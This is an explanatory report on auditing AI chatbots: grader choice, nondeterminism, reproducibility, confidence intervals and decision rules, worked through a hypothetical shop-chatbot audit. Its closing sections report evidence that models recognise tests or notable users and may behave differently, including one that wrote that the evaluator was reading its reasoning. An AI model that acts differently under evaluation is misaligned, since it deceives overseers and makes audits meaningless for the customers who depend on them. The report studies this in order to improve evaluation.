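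Meeting one of these standards is weak evidence of meeting the others. The chatbot's provider could hold a 42001 certificate after carefully assessing a 5% failure rate, deciding to accept it and documenting the decision. A two-person firm with no written procedures could sell a chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time, although the buyer would have less reason to expect the next update to be as good. An impartial auditor could use an unsuitable test on either product. *Who Audits Whom*, which grades audits for independence, concedes that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance".

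### How a new version or grader changes a score

MLCommons maintains AILuminate, one of the more fully documented standards for how chatbots behave. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate combines a set of prompts, written guidelines on which answers count as violations, and "evaluator" models that mark the answers. Changing any of these can change a system's score.

While preparing version 0.5, released in 2024, the benchmark's makers found problems that could have given people a false sense of safety, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0. A good score on version 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score on version 1.0, even if the chatbot gave identical answers.

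By October 2026, the written guidelines had reached version 1.4. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used them in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* to measure how well eight models keep to their safeguards when users try to bypass those safeguards. Under version 1.4, graders score each answer on, roughly, whether it presents a harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. Each type of hazard has its own threshold for a violation. Because the thresholds are separate from the scoring rubric, MLCommons can revise one without the other. A stricter threshold would turn some acceptable answers into violations, even though the answers and their rubric scores stayed the same.

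The eight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the ordinary prompts, before anyone disguised them. This figure can't be compared with a result from AILuminate's full set, which has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, because the team used only 264 ordinary prompts and chose them partly by looking at how models responded.

Maple and colleagues also found that model graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. This could decide whether the shop's chatbot passes. Suppose that 12 of its 1,000 answers really are failures, and that an automated grader catches them all but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 988 good answers. It will report about 17 failures, or 1.7%, which is within the buyer's 2% limit. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of the good answers will report about 22, or 2.2%, and the chatbot will fail. An auditor who names the test set but not the grader therefore leaves out information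 that could reverse the result.

### The completed record

The record below gives the details of the chatbot finding. Some entries are "unknown" because nobody can supply those details. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which includes a checklist for researchers who use AI to measure things, recommends marking them this way.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and access route | Customer-service chatbot, in the chat window of a trial shop that the provider set up for the buyer. Underlying model, according to the provider: Model A, release of 12 January 2026. System prompt, filters and hardware: unknown. |
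| Time window | 3 March 2026, 09:10 to 11:40 UTC. |
| Standard and version | Test set version 2.1, with the scoring rules of that version. |
| Prompts and settings | 1,000 prompts; an attached file lists their numbers. The auditor sent each prompt once, in English, in a new conversation. Sampling settings: unknown. |
| Raw outputs | An attached file contains all 1,000 answers and the time of each. The buyer and the provider both have a copy. |
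| Scoring | An automated grader, version 1.3, flagged 17 answers. Two people read them and confirmed 12 failures: 7 wrong prices or opening hours, 4 invented refund terms and 1 piece of unsafe advice about a product. They also read 100 of the other 983 answers and found no failures. |
| Exclusions | Version 2.1 has 1,150 prompts. The auditor left out the 150 that include a photograph, because the chat window accepts only text. The chatbot gave a complete answer to each of the other 1,000. |
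| Uncertainty | One run. The 1.2% is the failure rate on these 1,000 prompts and does not estimate the rate for customers' questions in general. |
| Auditor's interests | The buyer paid a fixed fee. The auditor has no other business with the buyer or the provider. |
| Corrections | None as of 10 March 2026. The auditor will add any correction as a new dated entry and leave this one unchanged. |

The test date is easy to include, but most researchers omit it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of those with full text available stated when the testing took place. Readers of the rest have to guess from the publication date, which may be a year or more after the testing.

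Keeping the raw outputs matters most for hosted systems, because the provider may change or retire the configuration before anyone can repeat the test. *The Measurement Revolution?* includes a checklist item on whether researchers have kept the model's outputs, so that others can reproduce the measurements without querying the model again. Someone could mark the 1,000 saved answers again in June with a better grader. This would check the original scoring, but not how the chatbot behaves in June.

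Exclusions are easy to hide. MLCommons (2026) reports that when an automated grader can't handle a prompt, benchmarks typically keep the prompt with an unreliable score or drop it without saying so, although such prompts often test the most difficult cases. Maple and colleagues, by contrast, disclosed that they ran twelve types of attack but left one out of their figures because of a problem with the evaluator.

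An auditor can also exclude material unintentionally. *Who Audits Whom* describes a check of 3,413 public web addresses in which the checkers discarded 82 because their tool might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the tool had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of such a file would prove that nobody had altered it since, but the file would still be incomplete. The paper therefore recommends that important records state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why.

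The entry on uncertainty follows a distinction made by NIST, the US standards institute. An evaluator may want to know how accurate a model is on the benchmark's own questions, or on a larger set that those questions represent. These two accuracies require different estimates of uncertainty, and evaluators often don't make clear which they mean. The auditor limited the claim to the benchmark's own questions because nobody had shown that they resemble what the shop's customers ask.

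### What current reporting formats leave out

No single format published in 2025 or 2026 requires everything in this record. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is detailed about the test itself. It was designed for reports on whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the exact model version, the number of questions, the grader and whether anyone checked it against human graders, the number of runs, and the uncertainty of the result. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. The points measure how well the developer reported its tests, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

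STREAM also covers details missing from the chatbot record, such as how human experts perform on the same questions and what results would disprove the developer's conclusion. But its summary checklist has no item for the date of the test, the full raw outputs, the auditor's funding or later corrections. These omissions make some sense for a developer's report on its own new model, but they would be more serious in an outside auditor's report on a product already in use.

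*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the auditor and the circumstances of the audit. Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to state who they are, how the developer selected and paid them, what access they had, and how readers can request corrections. They also ask for "obsolescence criteria", which are changes, such as further training, after which the findings may no longer apply. These criteria resemble validity conditions, but for findings. The format leaves the technical details of each kind of test to other guides, so an auditor would also need something like STREAM. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models and found that none gave obsolescence criteria, and only three disclosed how auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts.

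Two projects from 2026 put evaluation results into databases. *Every Eval Ever* stores one record per run, with the access route, settings, times and uncertainty. An optional separate file holds individual answers. Nobody can change a record once the database accepts it, so contributors handle mistakes through explicit corrections and retractions. The record shows whether the developer or an independent party ran the test, though this doesn't reveal who paid an independent party. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because stricter rules would exclude most existing results.

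In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine these records with information about the benchmarks and flag what is missing. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature or maximum answer length. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Some of the missing details may exist in papers or logs that the database didn't capture, but a reader who relies on the public record won't have them.

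A result might be hard to repeat even if its evaluation card has no missing settings, because the minimum list leaves out the random seed and the hardware. The cards also don't give a pass or fail. Reuel and colleagues wanted to make gaps visible without enforcing a particular standard.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for research papers. Its three core items are the exact model version, the scope of the claim about what AI can do, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. The date is not a core item, despite their finding about missing dates.

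### Who chooses the standard

An auditor could fill in every field and still have chosen a test that ignores what matters most. Staufer and colleagues note that the standards used to evaluate AI are inherently based on subjective human values. AILuminate 1.0 covers twelve categories of hazard but leaves out bias, because MLCommons considers that assessing it takes longer or repeated conversations. A chatbot could get an excellent grade and still treat customers differently according to their names. If choosing the test already decides which harms count, separating findings from verdicts doesn't keep value judgements out of the findings.

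A detailed record lets a reader apply different values to the same evidence. Version 2.1 gives a wrong opening time the same weight as unsafe advice about a product. A buyer who considers even one piece of unsafe advice unacceptable can see from the record that there was one, and reject the chatbot without paying for another test.

Contesting the standard itself can be harder. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, notes that many industry technical standards are available only to people who pay for a licence. AILuminate's official prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test but also stops outsiders from checking whether the prompts are any good. A practice set is public, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. A critic who got a worse score on the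 practice prompts could criticise the written guidelines but, under these rules, couldn't publish the score.

Naming a test set also doesn't show whether the auditor tried three others and reported the most flattering result. Manheim and colleagues argue that inconsistent standards for AI audits are multiplying, which would give an auditor more to choose from. The auditor could address this concern by publishing its choice of test set before running the test. Similarly, STREAM checks whether the developer registered in advance what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

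Neither step would widen the group of people who write the standards. Manheim and colleagues observe that people whom algorithms have treated unjustly rarely take part. The shop's customers would be the ones following the chatbot's unsafe advice, but the makers of version 2.1 decided to count that advice as one failure in 1,000, the same as a wrong closing time.

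## Whether a second auditor would get the same result

A second auditor could check the 12 failures in three ways. In a *re-analysis*, the auditor marks and counts the 1,000 saved answers again. In a *rerun*, the auditor sends the same prompts to the same chatbot by the same procedure. In a *replication*, the auditor tests the chatbot with other methods, such as different prompts or a different grader. Even if nobody made a mistake, a re-analysis could confirm all 12 failures while a rerun found 9 and a replication found 25.

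The ACM, a professional society for computing, calls a result reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if the group can obtain it with its own. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and seemed to supply the necessary code and data. For 13 of them, the attempt ended because the code or data turned out to be incomplete or unusable. The team ran the other five repeatedly and compared the published figures with the range of new ones. They partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none, though five studies are too few to show how often such results can be reproduced.

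Researchers sometimes withhold materials on purpose. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) tested a multi-stage language-model system on consumer records. Its accompanying files let readers verify the counts and calculations, but the raw prompts and answers are private, so readers can't grade the answers again.

### Chance in the answers

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran one safety benchmark five times on the same model. The scores varied enough that an unusually high or low one might have changed the paper's interpretation.

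Results can vary widely when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by nine public bodies, including the AI safety institutes of Singapore, Kenya and Britain. In one part, two models attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the tasks, and the other in 57%. If an auditor had allowed only one attempt per task, the results for about half the tasks would have depended partly on luck. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

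The auditor of the shop's chatbot sent each prompt only once. Suppose that 24 of the prompts fail half the time and the other 976 never fail. Runs would average 12 failures, about seven in ten runs would produce between 10 and 14, and no run could produce more than 24. Sending every prompt several times would show whether the chatbot has 12 reliable faults or a larger number of occasional ones.

### Arithmetic on shared servers

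A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make them identical because the model always picks the token with the highest score. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, Horace He asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

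The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up long sums. A busier server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order and give the candidate tokens slightly different scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

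He found that a typical model gives identical results for an identical batch, so the variation in answers does not come from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. It looks random to the customer only because nobody outside the company knows who else is using the server. He then rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten operations were slower, and in a separate test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built on this work. Only the provider of a hosted chatbot can turn such a feature on.

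Answers that differ can still get the same mark. The 1,000 answers about Feynman first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both correct. Safety scores can be less stable. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a test run twice on four models at temperature zero. At most one answer in 100 was identical in both runs. In one run, the models gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe answers out of 200, and the other run ranked them in a different order. The paper attributes this to batch-dependent arithmetic because the paired answers were the same at first, typically for 390 to 522 characters, and then diverged. That pattern fits the explanation, but a test with He's modified operations would have been stronger evidence.

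Hardware and numerical precision can also affect an audit's result. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) records a prediction that scores computed on two graphics processors would agree to within 0.05 at least 95% of the time, but they agreed that closely only 37% to 41% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes storing a model's weights in 16-bit numbers but calculating in 32-bit ones, which reduces rounding error without doubling the storage.

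### Prompts, tools and computing power

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore first got 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently, and Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

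On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the British, Singaporean and American institutes recorded scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 for the model. The American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions, but none of the institutes had made an error. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user gets.

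Developers and outside evaluators also get different results. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI, a research group, measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects the settings differed but couldn't confirm it, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperature.

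An agent's tools can affect its results more than the wording of its prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the *scaffold*, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's score on a programming benchmark by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperatures, a range that chance could explain because the benchmark has only 198 questions. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording an agent's instructions or removing one of its tools, partly because the agents worked around the missing tool.

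Even the computer an agent runs on can change its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model did the same tasks with the same scaffold under six settings for memory and processing power. It scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources only prevented crashes, but beyond that they also let the model use methods that were impossible with less. Two auditors could therefore follow the same written procedure on different machines and get different scores.

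### Human and model graders

A re-analysis avoids all these problems because it uses answers already on file, but someone still has to grade them. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 differently worded instructions that all used the same definition of harm. Depending on the wording, Claude graded between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. The rate was 15.3% under a prompt that called the grader a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% under another prompt with the same structure that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist".

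The effect of the wording depended on what the grader was marking. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe model under every wording. Verdicts varied most on answers about copyright, perhaps because people also disagree about when a paraphrase becomes a copy. Zhang had no human marks to compare with, so the experiment can't show which wording was right.

Human graders can also disagree with one another about the same transcript, as they did in another part of the joint exercise. There, Seah and colleagues compared human marks with those of two model graders on tasks involving fraud and leaked personal information. Depending on the language, one model grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. When agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, humans failed them for having started, but some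 model graders passed them because they hadn't finished. The model graders were usually more lenient than the humans, whereas Maple and colleagues' graders had tended to be too strict, so an auditor can't apply the same correction to every model grader.

Two graders can agree on a total but disagree about individual answers. For example, each could fail 12 answers, but a different 12. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), two OpenAI models judged 1,800 comparisons, and the overall shares of wins they awarded differed by no more than 0.025. The totals were close, but the models may still have disagreed on individual comparisons. Yang and Wang (2026) found that models with similar accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. When they re-analysed published studies that had used a model to label data, switching models sometimes changed the estimated effect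 by more than 80%.

### The choice of test items

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect of anything Seah and colleagues varied in the hacking tests. With the basic instructions, one model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, a harder set. An auditor asked to measure "hacking ability" could choose either. Individual items can also be faulty. One Intercode task told the agent to use encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An auditor who corrected the name would probably report a better score for the same model.

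Joint exercises provide less evidence about independent replication than their lists of participants suggest. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the three joint exercises published by the international network of institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. For the fraud and leakage tasks, Singapore ran the main tests, while the other institutes mostly translated tasks and marked answers. The institutes' disagreements therefore reveal a lot about grading, but little about whether two institutes would get the same result if they designed and ran separate tests.

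### Twelve failures and 25 failures

The auditor's record limits the 1.2% to the 1,000 prompts in the test. To compare it with another auditor's result, it helps to treat the prompts as a random sample from a large pool of similar questions and ask what failure rate the whole pool might have. The Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when failures are rare, gives a range:

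(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.012, *n* = 1,000 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 0.69% to 2.09%. Its upper end is just above the buyer's 2% limit, which matters for the decision rule.

Suppose that in June a second auditor sends 1,000 prompts and finds 25 failures, or 2.5%. If the true rate were the same both times, the best estimate would be 37 failures in 2,000, or 1.85%. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.0185 × 0.9815 × 2/1,000), or about 0.00603. Dividing the observed difference of 0.013 by this standard error gives a *z* of about 2.16 and a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.03. If only chance separated the two audits, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3 comparisons out of 100. Comparing the intervals by eye would be misleading, because the second runs from 1.70% to 3.66% and overlaps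 the first.

The result is evidence against chance, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot got worse or the second auditor used a stricter grader. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that when a system may have changed under the same name, we can't tell from a failed replication whether the claim was wrong, the method was different or the system was different. In March, for example, the automated grader flagged 17 answers before two people reduced the number to 12. If the second auditor reported a similar grader's flags without checking them, the fair comparison is 25 with 17, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.21.

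The auditors can investigate the gap by marking each other's saved answers. If the June grader also finds about 25 failures in the March answers, grading explains the gap. If both graders find about 12 failures in the March answers and 25 in the June answers, the auditors can compare prompts, settings and access routes, and then rerun the March procedure exactly. If the rerun also gives about 25 failures, the chatbot has probably changed. Chauvin and colleagues' test could support this conclusion using log-probabilities stored on both dates, but a chat window usually doesn't show them. If the provider has kept the March configuration, running it beside the June one would be the clearest test.

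Saved answers also allow a more sensitive test when both auditors used the same prompts. Suppose 10 prompts failed both times, 2 failed only in March and 15 failed only in June. If nothing had changed, about half of the 17 prompts with different results should have failed only in March and the rest only in June. A split at least as uneven as 2 to 15 would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 comparisons.

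Related prompts have the opposite effect and weaken the evidence. The Wilson interval assumes that each prompt provides separate information, but test makers often write several versions of one question. A chatbot with the wrong closing time on file may fail every version of a question about it. For groups of *m* prompts whose results have a within-group correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 200 questions in five versions each and a correlation of 0.25, the factor is 2, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 500 unrelated ones. The interval widens to about 0.55% to 2.59%. If the June prompts have the same structure, *z* falls to about 1.53 and the *p*-value rises to 0.13.

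An auditor therefore has to keep a record of which prompts belong together. Seah and colleagues accounted for such grouping with a hierarchical model that estimates variation between benchmarks and between tasks separately. Neither method covers differences in the auditors' equipment. Anthropic warns that these differences add to the statistical interval, and advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 percentage points between agents unless the setups match.

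### Publishing the prompts and answers

Publishing every prompt and answer would be the simplest way to allow all these checks. But developers could then train on the prompts, deliberately or by scraping the web, and a later model might pass because it had memorized them. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, counts this among the failures that leave scores looking good. Agents with web access may not need that training, since Epoch AI notes that they sometimes find the test questions online during the test.

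Keeping the prompts secret offers less protection than it seems to, because the shop chatbot's provider received all 1,000 when the auditor sent them. Epoch AI says some evaluators run private benchmarks on other hosts with better data security instead of on developers' own servers. This protects the questions, but in Epoch AI's tests the choice of host had the largest effect on the scores of open models.

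Privacy and misuse are stronger reasons to withhold material. If an auditor tests with real customers' messages, the answers may repeat names, addresses and complaints. A successful answer in a test about biological weapons could help someone build one. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard offers a compromise, with a template that includes a sample answer "redacted where necessary". Readers can see from one sample what kind of answer scored well, but they can't recalculate the score from it.

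Controlled access is a compromise in which the public sees the method, the counts and a few harmless examples, and approved auditors can examine the rest. The auditor can also publish a hash of the full file on the day of the test, so that anyone admitted later can check that the file hasn't changed. Outsiders don't always need the file. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition to predict when models will give unreliable answers, entrants submit programs and the organisers run them on isolated computers against hidden test questions. A second auditor could submit a new grader in the same way and receive only the marks.

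Such arrangements depend on who decides which auditors are admitted, because a provider with that power could refuse the auditor most likely to find 25 failures. Adan and colleagues argue that, besides access, independent evaluators need to control their methods, be able to publish what they find and be able to keep testing over time. The shop's buyer holds its own copy of the March answers, so it could give them to a second auditor without asking the provider, as long as the makers of the test set allow it.

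## From a finding to a verdict

Even if a second auditor marks the 1,000 saved answers again and confirms the 12 failures, the buyer can't conclude from this alone that the chatbot meets the 2% limit. That conclusion also depends on how the buyer allows for chance and on whether the test resembled how customers use the chatbot.

### The steps from test to certificate

The ISO/IEC vocabulary separates selection, determination, review, decision and attestation. For the chatbot, selection meant choosing version 2.1 of the test set, the trial shop and the 1,000 prompts that its chat window would accept. Determination meant sending the prompts and marking the answers. Product certification bodies use "evaluation" for only these two steps, according to *Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA). ISO (2020) also lists audits among the determination activities,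 so an auditor who assesses how far a chatbot meets a requirement has not yet made the decision.

The reviewer has to consider that the auditor sent every prompt in English and in a new conversation. If a third of the shop's customers write in Spanish, the reviewer should send the work back, however low the failure rate is. The reviewer needs to know about the shop's customers, and an expert in testing language models may not.

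A positive decision can then lead to an attestation. ISO (2025), in a draft guide to conformity assessment schemes, calls the provider's own attestation a declaration and notes that a buyer's attestation has no special name. The guide adds that an attestation doesn't by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. Keeping an attestation valid requires *surveillance*, or systematically repeating the assessment work. Nobody plans to test the chatbot again before its one-year certificate expires, so the certificate isn't backed by surveillance.

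### Decision rules and guard bands

ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, requires their reports to state that the results relate only to the items tested. A laboratory that boils one kettle 10,000 times can't vouch for the next kettle off the line. Likewise, the auditor's results relate only to whatever configuration produced the responses on 3 March.

The standard lets laboratories report that an item meets a specification. Such a statement must identify the results it covers, the specification, and the *decision rule*, which sets out how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty. The laboratory must agree on the rule with the customer beforehand unless the specification already contains one. A reader can therefore trace each verdict to a particular requirement and rule.

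JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from an international committee on measurement, describes two errors that a decision rule trades off. *False acceptance* means passing an item whose true value breaches the limit, and *false rejection* means failing one whose true value meets it. The guide calls the chances of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people each error usually harms.

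A *guard band* is the gap between the limit in the requirement and the limit the measured result must meet. Suppose a cable must hold 1,000 kg and the laboratory's measurement could be off by 20 kg. The laboratory might pass only cables that measure at least 1,020 kg, which gives a guard band of 20 kg. Widening this band reduces false acceptance and increases false rejection. A band can also be set to reduce false rejection instead, as when police fine a driver only if the reading exceeds the speed limit by more than the device's possible error.

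### Three rules applied to 12 failures

The buyer's 2% limit came without a rule for deciding whether the chatbot meets it. The simplest rule compares the measured 1.2% with 2%, and the chatbot passes. A stricter rule requires the upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval to be no higher than 2%. That upper end is 2.09%, so the chatbot fails. A third rule compares a one-sided 95% upper bound with 2%, which means replacing the 1.96 in the Wilson formula with 1.645. That bound is about 1.91%, so the chatbot passes.

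The two bounds differ because a two-sided interval splits its 5% chance of error between rates that are too high and rates that are too low. The buyer is worried only about rates above 2%, and the one-sided bound puts the whole 5% on the high side.

The table compares the rules on a test of 1,000 independent prompts. The last two columns give the approximate chance of passing a chatbot whose true failure rate is at the limit, and of failing one whose true rate is 1.2%.

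| Decision rule | Most failures that still pass | Verdict on 12 failures | Passes at a true rate of 2% | Fails at a true rate of 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate no higher than 2% | 20 | Pass | 56% | 1% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound no higher than 2% | 12 | Pass | 4% | 42% |
| Two-sided 95% upper bound no higher than 2% | 11 | Fail | 2% | 54% |

The first rule has no guard band, so a chatbot whose true rate is just over the limit would pass more than half the time. The other two have guard bands of eight and nine failures, and that difference of one failure reverses the verdict. The automated grader had flagged five more answers, which two people then cleared. If they had cleared only four, the count would have been 13 and the chatbot would have failed the one-sided rule too.

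A buyer who mainly fears false acceptance has good reason to choose the one-sided rule, since it addresses the buyer's question directly. But under this rule, a provider with a good chatbot would fail about four times in ten. More prompts would reduce both risks. If the auditor sent 4,000 independent prompts and again found 1.2% failures, the two-sided upper bound would be about 1.59%, and the chatbot would pass under all three rules. But if the 1,000 prompts were related, as in the earlier example, even the one-sided bound would rise to about 2.3%.

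It is better to agree on the rule before counting the failures, because an auditor who chooses it afterward can choose the verdict. The chatbot's certificate doesn't include a rule.

### Claims about rare failures

Even when a test finds no failures, the failure rate remains uncertain. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A chatbot that passed all 1,000 prompts could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 150 failures a month in the buyer's 50,000 conversations.

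The buyer might accept wrong closing times but want unsafe product advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, or about one case every two months. Supporting a claim that the chatbot meets that limit would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials. The March test took two and a half hours for 1,000 prompts, so 300,000 would take 750 hours at the same pace, or about a month of continuous testing. The provider might change the chatbot before the test ended. An automated grader that wrongly flagged 0.5% of good answers would produce about 1,500 false alarms for people to read.

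The March finding already counts heavily against the claim. The auditor found one piece of unsafe advice in 1,000 answers. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a test of that size would find any unsafe advice only about 1% of the time. The provider could respond by sending every question about product safety to staff. Checking that this handover works would probably take an auditor far fewer trials than measuring the chatbot's rate of unsafe advice.

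### Tests unlike real use

This arithmetic accounts only for chance in drawing prompts from a pool. If the pool leaves out angry customers, or customers who write half in Spanish, a million prompts from it will give a very precise estimate that doesn't cover those customers.

Engineers who put AI into industrial machinery have the same difficulty. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) describe a "semantic gap", meaning that nobody can write a specification that links every possible input to the correct output. A camera that stops a machine when someone comes too close has to work despite bad light, sensor noise and people in odd positions. Careful testing will miss some of the hazards, and others will appear only after the machine is in use.

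Their remedy is to keep checking the safety argument during operation. An engineer can set a threshold, such as five successive frames in which the camera fails to detect a person, and treat a breach as evidence that a claim in the argument no longer holds. The shop could similarly count refund disputes in which the chatbot quoted the wrong terms, and suspend use of the certificate as evidence of safety if the count exceeds a set number. This applies a decision rule to real use, but the count can rise only after customers have received wrong answers.

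### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in a test than in real use because it responds to signs that it is being tested. The Transluce experiment on user identity gives some idea of how sensitive models are to their surroundings. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported giving Claude models 280 user identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, other celebrities, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, the models received about 100 items per task.

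Claude reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said with well-known AI people than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confidence that it could solve hard problems. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, but refused borderline requests about as often for both groups. Individual names made more difference. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. In a further comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with an ordinary user, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

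An auditor would have trouble spotting this. In the main runs, the model mentioned a possible evaluation in its written reasoning in 1.5% of 14,066 trials, and the user's identity in 0.84%. Some older models had commented on the user far more often, GLM-4.6 in 64% of cases, but the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. But when the context said the user's job was to test Claude for misaligned behaviour, the model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning in as many as 48% of responses for some of the invented people.

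The experiment studied awareness of the user rather than awareness of a test, and it mostly measured stated confidence and grades. Nobody can convert a 1.4-point drop in confidence into a number of failed answers. Still, an auditor who tests the shop's chatbot from an account in the auditing firm's name is taking an avoidable risk.

The AI Security Institute's evidence is about the tests themselves. On 2 December 2026 it published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the institute's testing of models before release. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

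The 96% measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, not how often it then behaved differently. A model that suspected a test every time but always acted the same way would be easy to audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic has published a figure closer to the effect on behaviour. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge using readings of the model's internal state connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't adjust the test results. An auditor could try to estimate this by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and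 comparing the failure rates, though the model might still recognise the version without those signs as a test.

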